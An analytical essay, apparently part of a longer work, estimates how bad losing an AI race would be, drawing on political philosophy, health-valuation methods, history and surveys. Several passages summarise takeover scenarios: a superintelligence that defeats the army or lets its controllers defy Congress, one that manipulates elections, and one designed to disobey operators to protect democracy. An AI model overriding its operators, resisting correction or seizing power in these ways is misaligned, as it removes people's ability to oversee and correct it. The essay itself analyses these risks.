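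AI could make this worse by shaping what people want. A winner could use persuasive AI teachers and companions to raise children who saw no point in self-government, and who might then report great satisfaction in surveys. Pettit counts deceiving people or manipulating how they see their options as interference, so this would reduce their freedom even if unused power did not. Under a view of welfare based only on how people feel, it would not count as a harm.

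It is also unclear whose judgement L should reflect. Someone alive today who values self-government highly might rate life without it at only 0.4, while a grandchild born under the winner might rate the same life at 0.95. For a decision about whether to race now, the first rating reflects what the decision-maker fears, but the second may be a better guide to most of the lives that would follow, unless the winner had manipulated the grandchild into giving it.

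### How large the loss would be

The table gives rough figures for losers who are safe and as rich as they would have been had they won, but who would otherwise have governed themselves. The figures are judgements about what each philosopher's view implies, since none of them uses this scale.

| View | What the losers have lost | Plausible L |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare, with secure good treatment | Almost nothing | 0.95 to 1 |
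| Welfare, with a 1% annual risk of harsh rule | Security | About 0.8 |
| Non-interference | Whatever the winner forbids, plus security | 0.75 to 0.95 |
| Non-domination, as one good among several | Freedom in every important choice | 0.5 to 0.8 |
| Non-domination, as the basis of a worthwhile life | Most of what makes life worth having | 0.2 or less |

The lower figures apply only if victory would have left people free. Citizens who can't remove their own government already have a master in Pettit's sense, so a foreign victory would replace that master with another. People in a winning democracy would also have a master if their leaders used AI to escape elections. For both groups, domination would make winning and losing worse, so it might hardly affect the difference between the two.

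The choices of migrants and Bermuda's voters suggest that many people would put L nearer the top of the table than the bottom, provided the good treatment was secure. But those people could leave or change their minds, and the losers of an AI race might not be able to do either. Even perfect treatment wouldn't raise L much for anyone who thinks a worthwhile life requires having no master.

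## Rule by a dominant China or a dominant United States

How much the losers could rely on being treated well depends largely on who wins. Most writing in English about losing an AI race imagines China as the winner. Rendall and colleagues point out that China may not be racing. A Chinese victory could still be dreadful for everyone else, and so could an American one.

### A dictator nobody could overthrow

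In the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner describes how a dictator with superintelligence could stay in power permanently. Millions of robotic police could patrol the country, while AI systems loyal to the dictator assessed every citizen for dissent and used near-perfect lie detection to catch anyone hiding it. The robots would obey a single leader, so no general could stage a coup and no soldier could refuse to fire on a crowd. Aschenbrenner expects that the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), given this power, could completely enforce its own version of the truth.

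The evidence for this is mostly how the party treats people it already rules. Aschenbrenner points to the million Uyghurs it put in camps, the end of Hong Kong's freedoms and the surveillance of ordinary Chinese citizens. Only a few of the examples involve people abroad, such as police in China summoning parents whose child had attended a protest overseas. The weakest step in the argument is the inference from repression at home to a wish to rule foreigners, because the first doesn't prove the second. Aschenbrenner admits he doesn't know the party's intentions, and says it might "behave responsibly on the international stage, leaving each to their own".

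China's record abroad doesn't show clearly how it would treat countries it dominated. It took over Tibet in the 1950s and threatens to take Taiwan, but when it invaded India in 1962 and Vietnam in 1979, it withdrew within weeks from most of the land it had captured. It hasn't fought a large war since. That could mean Chinese leaders have little interest in governing foreigners, or only that they have never been strong enough to try.

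Amodei makes a more recent version of the case in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). Like Aschenbrenner, he expects AI to free autocrats from depending on people who might refuse inhumane orders. AI could also read the world's electronic messages and list everyone who disagreed with the government, even those who had never said so openly. A personal AI assistant could spend years shaping its user's opinions. If one country had these tools and the military power to overcome every other country, Amodei thinks the result could be a "global totalitarian dictatorship".

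Amodei ranks the CCP as the greatest danger, followed by democracies with advanced AI, then undemocratic countries that host large data centres, and then AI companies. He heads an American AI company that competes with Chinese ones, so he has a commercial interest in some of the policies he recommends, such as refusing to sell chips to China. But he also writes that Chinese people would be the most likely victims of the CCP's AI, and that they have no say in what their government does. If he is right, ordinary Chinese people might gain little from a Chinese victory.

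Stopping one country from dominating might not prevent this kind of rule. Amodei warns that the world could divide, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, into several autocratic blocs that can repress their own people but cannot conquer one another.

### How long it would last

The worry about permanent totalitarianism is older than the current AI race. The economist Bryan Caplan discussed it in *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter in a 2008 book on global catastrophes. In an extract on Econlib (2005), Caplan explains why he thinks past totalitarian governments didn't last. Every leader dies, and a successor may not believe in the system. A government could try to keep future leaders away from foreign ideas, but a country that cuts itself off falls behind its rivals. Mikhail Gorbachev, who had travelled in Western Europe before he came to power, fits this account well.

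A worldwide government would have no rivals, so it could isolate its future leaders without falling behind. Caplan therefore thinks the greatest political danger is a movement towards world government, and the greatest technological danger is anything that solves the problem of succession. *Stable totalitarianism*, by the career-advice group 80,000 Hours, describes how AI could solve it. A dictator could give an AI control of the army and the police and instruct it to pursue the same goals after the dictator's death. The AI could keep those goals from changing over time by using error correction, which computers already use to keep copied data intact.

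Writing on Econlib in 2008, Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century below 1%, partly because a dictator would first have to dominate much of the world, and it expects everyone else to resist.

These numbers are too low to use for L, the value of losing, because L applies only once a rival has won. Suppose an autocracy has a 5% chance of winning, and lasting totalitarianism has a 1% chance overall and could arise only from such a victory. If an autocracy wins, the chance of lasting totalitarianism is then 20%.

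A 2008 post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog by law professors, offered a guess that a single world government, if one existed, would have a "far less than 50%" chance of becoming totalitarian within a century or two. The guess was about a government that countries set up by agreement, which would be very unlikely to start out totalitarian. A Chinese victory would instead put a one-party state in charge from the first day.

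For people alive at the time of the defeat, the regime's brutality would matter more than whether it lasted forever. Someone aged 40 at the defeat would gain nothing if the regime fell 60 years later. The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for only four years but killed about a quarter of the population.

### Would secure rulers ease off?

Some people who would prefer the United States to win still expect life under a dominant CCP to be tolerable or even fairly good for most people. Governments police speech largely because they fear losing power. If everyone knew a revolt was impossible, and small drones could stop anyone who turned violent, the party could let people complain, publish and perhaps march. Superintelligence might also let the state plan an economy without disasters like the Great Leap Forward, the industrial campaign that led to the famine of 1959 to 1961. On this view, the average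 person could be well off and might even have somewhat more personal freedom than people in China have today.

That average could hide a lot of suffering. Tibetans and Uyghurs could lose their languages and religions, but there are so few of them that the average would change only slightly. Freedom of speech is also worth less when nothing anyone says can change what the government does.

The main objection, which the optimists themselves raise, is that firmly established authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed their control. Totalitarian governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the 20th century, but in *The totalitarian threat* Caplan thinks they needed only a small fraction of that brutality to stay in power, and used most of it to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants. In 1937 and 1938 the Soviet authorities executed almost 700,000 people for political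 offences, although no organised opposition could have threatened Stalin. A ruler with nothing to fear could therefore still use brutality to change what people believe.

Repression usually eased most when a leader died. Within months of Stalin's death in 1953, his successors released about a million prisoners from labour camps, and over the next few years they freed many political prisoners. After Mao died in 1976, the CCP let farmers leave the communes and let far more people trade, travel and study abroad, though it also sent the army against protesters in 1989. These changes came about because the new rulers wanted different things, not because either party had become more secure. If AI kept one ruler alive for centuries, or carried out a dead ruler's wishes, the losers would miss their best chance of milder treatment.

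Today's CCP cares more about growth and order than about remaking people, so Mao's rule may be a poor guide to it. Most people in Shanghai live comfortably if they stay out of politics. In Xinjiang, however, officials have tried to change what people believe as well as what they do, because they regard some ordinary religious habits as extremism. How Americans fared under a dominant China might depend on whether Beijing saw their attachment to elections and free speech as a harmless local custom or as a belief to be changed.

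### American dominance seen from China

Chinese officials describe American power much as Aschenbrenner describes Chinese power. In February 2023 the Foreign Ministry published *US Hegemony and Its Perils*, a long list of American invasions, coups, sanctions and restrictions on technology. The next month Xi Jinping accused Western countries, led by the United States, of containing, encircling and suppressing China. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. These statements show what the government wants people to believe, though most of the invasions and coups on the list did happen. Chinese citizens' own views are much harder to find out because the government censors them.

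American plans for AI also give Chinese leaders reasons to worry. Katzke and Futerman point to an earlier essay in which Amodei hopes that democracies will use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and bring about an "eternal 1991". Many Americans remember 1991 as the year the Cold War ended well, but the CCP remembers it as the year the Soviet communist party lost power and the Soviet Union broke up. Soon after taking power, Xi told officials that the Soviet party had fallen because none of its members was man enough to resist.

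In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wants democratic intelligence services to use AI to weaken autocracies from the inside, and raises the possibility that autocracy will no longer be an acceptable form of government once AI is powerful. A Politburo member could reasonably conclude that an American victory would end the Chinese Communist Party's rule and perhaps put its leaders on trial.

China's nuclear weapons currently protect it from American domination. According to Katzke and Futerman, Chinese strategists rely on each side remaining vulnerable to the other, even though the American arsenal is larger. A superintelligence that could find and disable China's missiles would end that protection. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about an AI race in which the players who were behind regularly attacked the leader.

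Ordinary Chinese citizens might fear the collapse of their state more than American rule. Russia's official output fell by about 40% between 1990 and 1998, and Russian men's life expectancy fell from about 64 years to under 58 between 1990 and 1994. The United States didn't occupy Russia or intend any of this, and economists still argue about the causes. In Iraq, where the United States did overthrow the government, about 200,000 civilians died violently in the years after 2003. American forces killed only a minority of them, but the invasion had removed the state that kept the other armed groups in check. A similar breakdown in China, with its 1.4 billion people, could kill millions.

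Democracy at home does not guarantee that a country will respect democracy abroad. In 1954 the United States helped overthrow Guatemala's elected president, and some 200,000 people died in a later civil war there, but few American voters paid much attention.

The United States has also treated defeated people well. In Japan it kept the emperor, imposed a democratic constitution, gave tenant farmers land and ended the occupation within seven years. Similar reforms in China would give its people political rights they have never had. Taiwan, which shares much of its culture with the mainland, has been a successful democracy since the 1990s, so there is no reason to think people on the mainland couldn't make democracy work.

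For some Chinese citizens, L could even be above 1. A Uyghur prisoner or a jailed lawyer might be better off if Beijing lost than if it won, provided the American victory was peaceful. The usual scale treats victory as the best outcome, so it works poorly for people who fear their own government most.

### Whether a victorious America would stay democratic

The case for preferring an American victory depends on the United States remaining a democracy afterwards. Rendall and colleagues observe that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators inside the country. They add that the Trump administration has announced it wants "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend.

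*By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* argues that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would probably produce a dictatorship whoever built it. In its scenario, DARPA, the American military's research agency, builds the first one, and the head of the training programme decides to seize power. If the president sends the army to capture the data centres, the ASI defeats the army. If Congress orders the agency to hand over the system, the agency refuses. Elections and courts would survive only if the person in control allowed them to.

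The essay describes two ways to avoid this. In one, AI improves slowly, many people control it at each stage, and no new system can overpower all the copies of the previous one. In the other, the ASI protects democracy and disobeys anyone who tries to abolish democracy. Katzke and Futerman similarly think that an ASI would have to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, much as a soldier should refuse an illegal order. They doubt that a country could design such a system properly while racing in secret.

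An AI that defends democracy against everyone has a serious drawback, because if nobody can change its instructions, nobody can correct its designers' mistakes. *By Strong Default* also points out that such an AI could prevent people from ever adopting a better form of government than democracy.

A commenter on the essay thinks that "strong default" overstates the danger. Dozens of developers in rival countries are working on AI, so nobody may gain a monopoly. People also predicted that nuclear weapons would lead to world dictatorship, and that didn't happen. Insiders often leak, resign or sabotage when their boss attempts something illegitimate, and data centres need electricity and workers from the country around them. The first two points don't help much here, because they cast doubt on whether anyone would gain a decisive strategic advantage, and L assumes that someone does. The points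 about insiders and data centres still apply, at least until robots can run the power stations. A would-be dictator might therefore fail in the first years after a victory but succeed later.

Elections might also continue but mean little. In another discussion of *By Strong Default*, a commenter argues that a superintelligence could get any result it wanted by manipulating public opinion, without breaking any law.

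Goldstein and Salib are more optimistic in *Liberalism Forever* (2026). They think that people who worry about the far future underestimate liberal institutions, which have survived many earlier predictions of disaster. The Volokh Conspiracy noted in 2008 that no totalitarian movement had ever taken power in an advanced, long-established democracy. This is good evidence that such democracies can survive wars and depressions, but weaker evidence that they can survive AI, which could let someone seize power without the cooperation of thousands of soldiers, police officers and clerks.

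For people outside both countries, how much it matters which one wins depends heavily on whether the United States would remain a democracy. Suppose they would value life under a democratic America at 0.8 and life under a dictator of either country at 0.4. If the United States were certain to remain a democracy, an American victory would be twice as good for them as a Chinese one. If it had only an even chance, an American victory would be worth 0.6, and the difference would be half as large.

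### The Vassal's Wager

The Vassal's Wager is the bet a middle power makes when it backs one superpower and hopes to be treated well afterwards. The bet succeeds only if the patron builds superintelligence first, avoids a ruinous war, keeps control of the AI, and then respects its ally's independence when nothing forces it to. As an invented example, if the patron has a 60% chance of winning the race, an 80% chance of avoiding a ruinous war and an 80% chance of keeping control of the AI, it has a 38% chance of doing all three. If it then has a 70% chance of respecting its ally's independence, the bet has a 27% chance of succeeding.

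The ally could do little about the last step, because the winner would no longer need the ally's bases or chips. An ally of China would be taking the same risk.

Chatham House gives a more encouraging example of alignment in the United Arab Emirates, which it calls "a valued partner, not a vassal state". The UAE used its money, energy and location to get access to advanced American models and a place in the American network of data centres. However, it could bargain because Washington wanted its help in an ongoing competition. While that competition continues, other allies could demand lasting protections, such as military AI that complies with international law and a right to inspect the instructions its makers gave it.

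Some leaders of middle powers already describe their position in similar terms. At Davos in January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said a country that bargains alone with a dominant power ends up with "the performance of sovereignty while accepting subordination". He wanted Canada to work on AI with other democracies so that it wouldn't have to choose between dominant states and giant technology companies.

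American sanctions give a small example of what subordination could mean for someone in an allied country. In 2025 the United States sanctioned several judges of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. One of them, Nicolas Guillou of France, told *Le Monde* that American companies had closed his accounts and that an online travel agency had cancelled his booking for a hotel in France. Some banks outside the United States also stopped serving him. France and the Netherlands are American allies with their own courts and parliaments, but they couldn't restore the services he had lost.

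Today officials must put some effort into choosing each target of American sanctions, and the sanctions hurt only because so much business runs through American companies. A dominant America with capable AI could automatically sanction millions of people whose opinions it disliked. It could do this without sending soldiers or stopping its allies from holding elections.

### How much the distant future counts

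People who expect fairly high average welfare under a dominant CCP may still think its victory would be a disaster, because they care about everyone who might ever live and fear that the future would be pleasant but far worse than it could have been.

Their reason is that nobody yet knows what the best future would be like. Ideas such as ending slavery, giving women equal rights and taking animal suffering seriously began with small groups whom most people thought odd. A society that lets such groups argue, publish and experiment is more likely to find the next such idea than one with an official ideology. Aschenbrenner similarly wants democracies to win less because their values are right than because they can find and correct their mistakes. If trillions of people eventually live on other planets, a mistake that nobody is allowed to correct could matter more than everything that happened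 to the people who lost the race.

This argument counts against a Chinese victory only if an American one would keep society open. If the pessimists about American democracy are right, either victory could fix one group's values in place. An open society can also ignore good arguments for a long time, as Americans have done with those against factory farming.

Suppose that an excellent future is worth 100 times as much as a merely pleasant one, and that a victory by either country would lead to one of the two. If a Chinese victory has a 2% chance of leading to the excellent future, its expected value is 2.98, counting the pleasant future as 1. The table compares this with the value of an American victory, which is set at 1 when calculating L.

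| Chance of an excellent future if the US wins | Value of an American victory | L for a Chinese victory |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.90 | 0.27 |
| 5% | 5.95 | 0.50 |
| 2% | 2.98 | 1.00 |

Someone who cares only about people alive today, and expects them to live equally pleasant lives either way, would put L close to 1 in every row. Someone who counts the whole future and believes the first row would accept up to a 73% chance of extinction to avoid certain defeat. These two people could disagree about whether to race even if they agreed completely about what life in a Chinese-led world would be like.

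The answer also depends on whether a Chinese-led regime could liberalise over the centuries, a possibility that extinction would rule out. If this possibility raised the chance of an excellent future after a Chinese victory from 2% to 5%, L in the first row would double to about 0.55.

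## Whether subjugation can be worse than death

L, the value of losing, falls below 0 only if losing would be worse than death. Censorship and lower incomes are not nearly that bad. But the leaders of a winner nobody could stop might enjoy cruelty or think their enemies deserve to suffer, and even a small chance of that could lower L a lot.

On this scale, a life has negative value if the person living it would rather be dead. The judgement covers the rest of the person's life, so a bad period isn't enough. A prisoner might find a year of torture worse than death while it lasted and still choose to endure it for thirty good years afterwards.

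### How health economists put numbers below zero

Health economists score people's health so that they can compare treatments that lengthen life with treatments that improve it. Many use a questionnaire called the EQ-5D, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. Researchers convert the answers into a score on which 1 is full health and 0 is equivalent to death, according to ISPOR's *How Is Health Valued in the United Kingdom?* (2026). The score can be negative, which means that a state of health is rated as worse than death.

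The scores come from asking members of the public about imaginary states of health. An interviewer asks how many years in full health would be as good as ten years in a given state. If the answer is six, the state is worth 0.6. Some people say they would rather die immediately than spend ten years like that. The interviewer then offers them ten healthy years followed by ten years in the state, and asks how many healthy years followed by death would be just as good. Someone who answers five is giving up five healthy years to avoid the ten bad ones, so the state is worth −0.5.

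Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues used this method with 1,200 adults in 2023 for *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026). The worst state, with extreme problems in all five areas, was valued at −0.567. Ten healthy years followed by ten years in that state are therefore worth about 4.3 healthy years. Interviews in the 1990s gave the worst state a similar value, −0.594. NICE, which assesses medicines for the English health service, confirmed in August 2026 that it would adopt the new values, according to ABPI's *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*. Public bodies therefore already make decisions on the assumption that some lives are worse than death.

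How many health states people rate as worse than death depends on the circumstances they imagine. *Does context matter?* reports that UK respondents rated about 12% of the possible states as worse than death when given no context, and about 25% when they imagined having three months to live with limited support. The share also at least doubled in Australia and Ireland.

The method can't measure anything below −1. *New methods for modelling EQ-5D-5L value sets* explains that some respondents would rather die now than have ten healthy years followed by ten years in the worst state. Researchers record their answer as −1, although the true value could be much lower. Other respondents never go below 0, perhaps because they don't believe any state is worse than death. An average of −0.567 therefore combines answers from people who may disagree about whether any state is worse than death.

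### What people fear and what they can live with

Emily Rubin, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, and colleagues asked 180 hospital patients to rate various conditions on a five-point scale from "worse than death" to "much better than death". The patients were 60 or older and had serious illnesses such as advanced cancer or heart failure. Advisory Board's *What's worse than death?* (2016) gives the approximate results.

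| Condition | Patients who rated it equal to or worse than death |
|---|---|
| Bowel and bladder incontinence | 70% |
| Relying on a breathing machine | 70% |
| Being unable to get out of bed | 70% |
| Being confused all the time | 60% |
| Relying on a feeding tube | 55% |
| Needing care around the clock | Just over 50% |

The Pennsylvania Gazette reports that slightly more than half of respondents rated incontinence as worse than death, not equal to it. But a large majority thought using a wheelchair, staying at home all day or being in constant moderate pain would be better than death.

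Rubin doubts that most of these patients would really rather die than become incontinent. In CHIBE's *What Do Hospitalized Patients Say Would Be Worse Than Death?*, she points out that most of them weren't in the conditions they were rating. People asked about one problem tend to overlook the rest of their lives and underestimate how well they would adapt. Advisory Board describes a 2004 study in which most healthy people said they would refuse treatment to prolong a low-quality life. Nearly all the dying people in the study, whose quality of life was low, said they would accept any treatment that gave them even a few more days.

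*People in states worse than dead* (Bernfort, Gerdle and colleagues, 2018) found that 115 of 6,611 Swedes aged 65 or over had health problems that British valuations from the 1990s rated as worse than death. About 45% of the 115 said they were happy or fairly happy, and fewer than 15% were very dissatisfied with their lives. The survey was postal, so it probably missed some of the people in the worst condition. Even so, many people evidently find life worth living in states that others imagine to be worse than death.

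Americans imagining Chinese rule, or Chinese people imagining American rule, may underestimate how much they would adapt, much as healthy people do when they imagine illness. But adapting to cruelty is harder than adapting to a wheelchair, because a torturer can switch to another kind of pain when a victim gets used to one.

### People who lived under slavery or in camps

Most people in slavery went on living even when they could have killed themselves. Official figures for Cuba in 1862 imply that about 35 of every 100,000 enslaved people killed themselves that year. Among Chinese contract labourers, many of whom recruiters had tricked or kidnapped, the rate was about 500 per 100,000. At that rate, which is roughly fifty times today's world average, about 4% of the labourers would have killed themselves over an eight-year contract.

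The evidence from Nazi camps is less clear. The writer Primo Levi, who survived Auschwitz, thought that suicide was rare there, while some researchers have estimated far higher rates than in ordinary life. The camps' records are unreliable, and guards shot anyone who approached the fence, so it can be hard to tell whether a death was suicide. Historians estimate that 3,000 to 4,000 German Jews killed themselves during the deportations of 1941 to 1943, many after learning they were on a deportation list.

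Taken at face value, these figures suggest that even slavery is usually better than death, but they may miss people who stayed alive despite finding their lives worse than death. Captors often prevented suicide. Crews of slave ships strung nets around the decks to stop captives from jumping overboard, and force-fed those who refused to eat. Many people also stayed alive because they feared dying, believed that suicide was a sin or couldn't abandon their children.

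Hope makes these choices even harder to interpret. Suppose a prisoner expects three more years in a camp, each worth −0.5, followed by a 10% chance of release into 30 years worth 0.8 each and a 90% chance of death. The camp years are worth −1.5 in total and the chance of freedom is worth 2.4, so it makes sense for the prisoner to go on living, even though every year in the camp is worse than death. If the winner's power were permanent, the losers might have no such hope, and the same treatment could push L below 0.

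Some enslaved people judged slavery to be worse than death. In 1856 Margaret Garner escaped from Kentucky to Ohio with her family. When slave catchers surrounded the house where they were hiding, she killed her two-year-old daughter rather than let them take the child back. Far more people risked their own lives by running away or rebelling, but that is weaker evidence. Someone who accepts a 30% risk of death for a good chance of freedom thinks slavery is much worse than freedom, but may not think it is worse than death.

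This evidence suggests that surveillance, forced assimilation and even forced labour would leave L above 0 for most people. L would probably fall below 0 only if the winner inflicted severe suffering for a long time and left its victims no hope that it would end.

### Russell and Hook

By the late 1950s both the United States and the Soviet Union had hydrogen bombs, and people in the West argued about whether it was better to be "red" or dead. The philosophers Bertrand Russell and Sidney Hook debated this in the American magazine *The New Leader* in 1958. Russell wanted both sides to disarm, but in answer to a hypothetical question he had said that if the Soviet Union refused all reasonable terms, he would favour the West disarming alone, even if this led to communist rule everywhere. The Harvard Crimson points out that his book *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare* never advocates surrender.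 Critics tended to ignore the difference between his hypothetical answer and what he actually proposed, and *The Quick and the Dead*, an article from the period, describes his campaign as arguing for "life" at all costs.

Russell's reasoning went roughly like this:

1. An all-out nuclear war might kill everyone.
2. Worldwide communist rule would be terrible, but people would survive it, and later generations could reform or overthrow it.
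3. Nobody can recover from extinction.
4. So if war and communist rule were the only choices, communist rule would be better.

Russell gave the example of the Mongols. Genghis Khan was as brutal as Stalin, but his grandson Kublai ruled over a civilised court.

Russell had earlier been more willing to fight. In October 1945, when only the United States had atomic bombs, he wrote that he would prefer an atomic war to worldwide domination by a government as evil as the Nazis. His view of tyranny needn't have changed by 1958, because a war then might have killed everyone, rather than the millions an atomic war would have killed in 1945.

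Hook, by contrast, valued freedom above mere survival, and thought free people should be ready to risk nuclear war rather than surrender. Hook (1962) described what was at stake as the freedom to "say 'no' to tyranny". But he also thought the choice between war and surrender was "patently absurd", because he was convinced the West could avoid both if it was prepared to defend itself with nuclear weapons. He thought a West that seemed ready to give in would encourage Soviet leaders to demand more, and might end up "both Red and Dead". Russell's argument also depended on communist countries not fighting each other, but the Soviet Union and China, both nuclear-armed by then, fought on their border in 1969.

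Much of this disagreement was about probabilities. If being ready to fight carried only a 1% risk of extinction, and surrender meant certain domination, then anyone with an L below 0.99 should have agreed with Hook. Hook also had a reason to sound willing to die whether or not he was, because a threat of nuclear war doesn't deter an enemy who thinks it is a bluff. The slogan "better dead than red" is therefore poor evidence of how much the people who said it would have valued life under communism. One contributor to *The Cold War and the West* (1962), a collection of essays that included Hook's, rejected both slogans because he thought it pointless to choose between war and surrender while other courses were still open.

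### Kavka, Lackey and Hardin

In the early 1980s several philosophers tried to compare the risks more carefully. Douglas Lackey argued in 1982 that the United States should give up its nuclear weapons even if the Soviet Union kept its own. He ranked a nuclear war between two armed sides as by far the worst outcome, a Soviet nuclear attack on a disarmed America as the second worst, and Soviet domination as much less bad than either. He calculated that deterrence was justified only if it made nuclear war fifteen times less likely than disarmament would, and he didn't believe it did.

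Gregory Kavka agreed that nuclear war would be worse than Soviet domination but still favoured deterrence, because he thought the Soviet Union was much more likely to dominate a disarmed America than to fight an armed one. Since nobody knew the real probabilities, he proposed choosing whichever option gave the best chance of avoiding both disasters, as long as neither disaster was vastly worse than the other. Russell Hardin also ranked nuclear war as the worst outcome, but put mutual disarmament above both deterrence and disarming alone. A country that disarms alone gives its rival less reason to follow. Lackey (1983) replied to both in *Disarmament Revisited*.

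All three thought Soviet domination would be better than nuclear war, and they disagreed mainly about how to weigh the probabilities. L matters to this dispute. Suppose deterrence carries a 2% chance of extinction and a 5% chance of domination, while disarmament carries a 0.5% chance of extinction and a 30% chance of domination. Kavka's rule favours deterrence because its total chance of disaster is 7%, compared with 30.5% for disarmament. If the aim is the highest average value, disarmament is better when L is above 0.94.

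McMahan (1986) defends accepting a higher chance of a bad outcome to reduce the chance of a far worse one, provided the increase isn't much larger than the reduction. He concludes that the United States would do better to give up nuclear weapons and rely on other defences, and that the same reasoning applies to the Soviet Union. The argument depends on how much worse extinction is than domination. If future generations count, extinction is enormously worse because it prevents all their lives, whereas domination might last only a few decades.

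The history of Eastern Europe supports this reply. Soviet domination there ended after about 45 years. Poland's population grew from about 24 million in 1946 to 38 million in 1989, and hardly anyone now thinks those Poles would have been better off dead. But Poles had help from outside. Western radio stations broadcast to them, and they could see that people in free countries were richer. If the Soviet Union had ruled the whole world, its rule might have lasted much longer.

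One argument for preferring subjugation to death is that subjugation can end. Permanent domination through AI would weaken that argument, but it wouldn't necessarily be worse than extinction, because billions of people might still have lives worth living. If life under the winner is worse than death, though, permanent rule is worse than extinction, and the harm grows with every century it lasts.

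### The slogan in an AI race

Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang about officials gambling with AI, which begins with the slogan "Better dead than Red". In their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe the choice as "risk omnicide or lose" and fear "global Russian roulette" if several powers take the risk. If two countries each run an independent 10% risk of losing control of AI, the chance that at least one of them does is 19%. With five countries, it is 41%.

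Rendall and colleagues use the passage to explain why even responsible governments might cut corners on safety if they think a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage. They also think losing control of superintelligence could be far worse than being overtaken or provoking a war, even a nuclear one. This puts them close to Russell on the choice between domination and extinction.

Hook's argument works less well for AI than it did for nuclear weapons. Deterrence succeeds when nobody uses the weapons, so a country could be willing to risk extinction and, with luck, never come close to it. A country that races to superintelligence has to build the dangerous system to win, so it can't avoid the risk by deterring its rival.

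### Rulers who want others to suffer

The best argument for an L below 0 is that the winner's rulers might treat suffering as a goal. Rulers who only want obedience, land or money have no reason to keep people in agony once they have given in, but sadists do, and so do rulers who believe the losers deserve endless punishment.

David Althaus and Tobias Baumann wrote about such rulers in the 2020 essay *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*. They define malevolence as high levels of psychopathy, narcissism, sadism and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people for one's own ends). They argue that people with these traits are more likely to seek power and more willing to lie and kill to get it, so they are probably more common among dictators than in the general population. They give Hitler, Stalin and Mao as likely examples. Advanced technology could make such a person much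 more dangerous, and they recommend research on tests for malevolence that are hard to cheat.

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a more recent essay, also considers people who do terrible things out of sincere conviction. Fanatics are certain that they are right, hate those they see as evil and accept any means of defeating them. The essay roughly classifies 69% of deaths from mass violence since 1800 as caused by fanatics. It lists the Khmer Rouge's Tuol Sleng prison among the places where torture seemed to go beyond what was needed to get information or frighten opponents.

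The authors surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, Britain, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia to find out how common the wish for extreme punishment is. They asked whether people agreed that humanity should create hell if it didn't exist, and whether they wanted, or would themselves create, a system that made deserving people feel unbearable pain forever. Respondents counted as "consistent and concerning" only if they agreed with one of these statements, chose "Forever" in a separate question about how long the punishment should last, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserved it.

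By this test, 11–14% of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan wanted to create hell, as did 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. One author puts the range across the different statements at about 16–19% for China and 10–14% for the United States. Religion can't explain the Chinese figures, since most people in China are atheists or agnostics. People who wanted to create hell tended to score higher on sadism and fanaticism, although these links were modest.

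There are good reasons to doubt the numbers. The analysis included only 1,084 of the 3,082 respondents. It excluded people who failed two attention checks, admitted to answering dishonestly, gave impossible birth years or gave percentages that didn't come close to adding up. The respondents came from online panels, which don't represent whole countries, and translation may have changed what the questions meant. If each country contributed about 180 people, a result of 17% has a margin of error of more than five percentage points, so chance alone could explain much of the gap between China and the United States.

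One reader noticed that in the unfiltered data, a quarter of Chinese respondents seemed to think that at least 58% of humanity deserved unbearable pain forever. After filtering, that figure fell to 10% of humanity. The reader inferred that Chinese participants had been less careful and that some careless answers had probably survived the filter. One of the authors replied that people answering at random would rarely pass the test, because "Forever" was the last of 11 options. This is correct, since a random answer to any one statement would pass less than 4% of the time. The author also reported that including the excluded respondents hardly changed the results. But if they had been answering at random, including them should have lowered the percentages. Some may have meant what they said, and others may just have kept clicking at the extreme end of the scale.

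Even accurate figures would be weak evidence of how a winner would behave. People can agree with a statement about hell without having to act on it, and most who agree are probably thinking of murderers, not a defeated country. Ordinary Chinese and American citizens also wouldn't decide what happened to the losers. The essay describes today's CCP as pragmatic and regards only Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan as clearly under fanatical governments, none of which seems likely to win an AI race. The survey does show that a ruler who wanted to inflict extreme suffering could probably find supporters in any of the six countries.

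Past tyrants also never inflicted their worst treatment on most of their subjects. Stalin's camps and labour colonies held about 2.5 million people in 1950, or roughly 1.4% of the Soviet population. An average loser's chance of a fate worse than death is therefore probably much lower than the chance that a cruel ruler takes power. But Stalin needed guards, food and railways, and his prisoners eventually died. A ruler with capable AI could torture far more people without anyone's help, and might use advanced medicine to keep them alive.

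### How much a small chance matters

If losing has a 99% chance of being worth 0.8 and a 1% chance of being worth −10, L is about 0.69. If the terrible outcome is worth −100 instead, L is about −0.21, and certain death would be better than losing, even though losing would almost always turn out fairly well. The table also varies the probability of the terrible outcome.

| Chance of the terrible outcome | L if it is worth −1 | L if it is worth −10 | L if it is worth −100 |
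|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| 1% | 0.78 | 0.69 | −0.21 |
| 5% | 0.71 | 0.26 | −4.24 |

Someone who gives an outcome −10 would accept up to a 9% chance of it to escape certain death, if victory were the only other possible result. At −100, they would accept only about a 1% chance. Ordinary bad health is far less bad than either value. If winning means 40 healthy years, then 40 years in the worst EQ-5D state would be worth about −0.57. To reach −10, the suffering would have to be about 18 times as intense or last 18 times as long.

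Anyone who worries about a small chance of extinction has reason to worry about a small chance of something worse. It would be odd to treat a 1% risk of everyone dying as an emergency and ignore a 1% risk of everyone being tortured. Capping how bad an outcome can be also has strange results. If no outcome can score below −1, a thousand years of torture may count the same as fifty.

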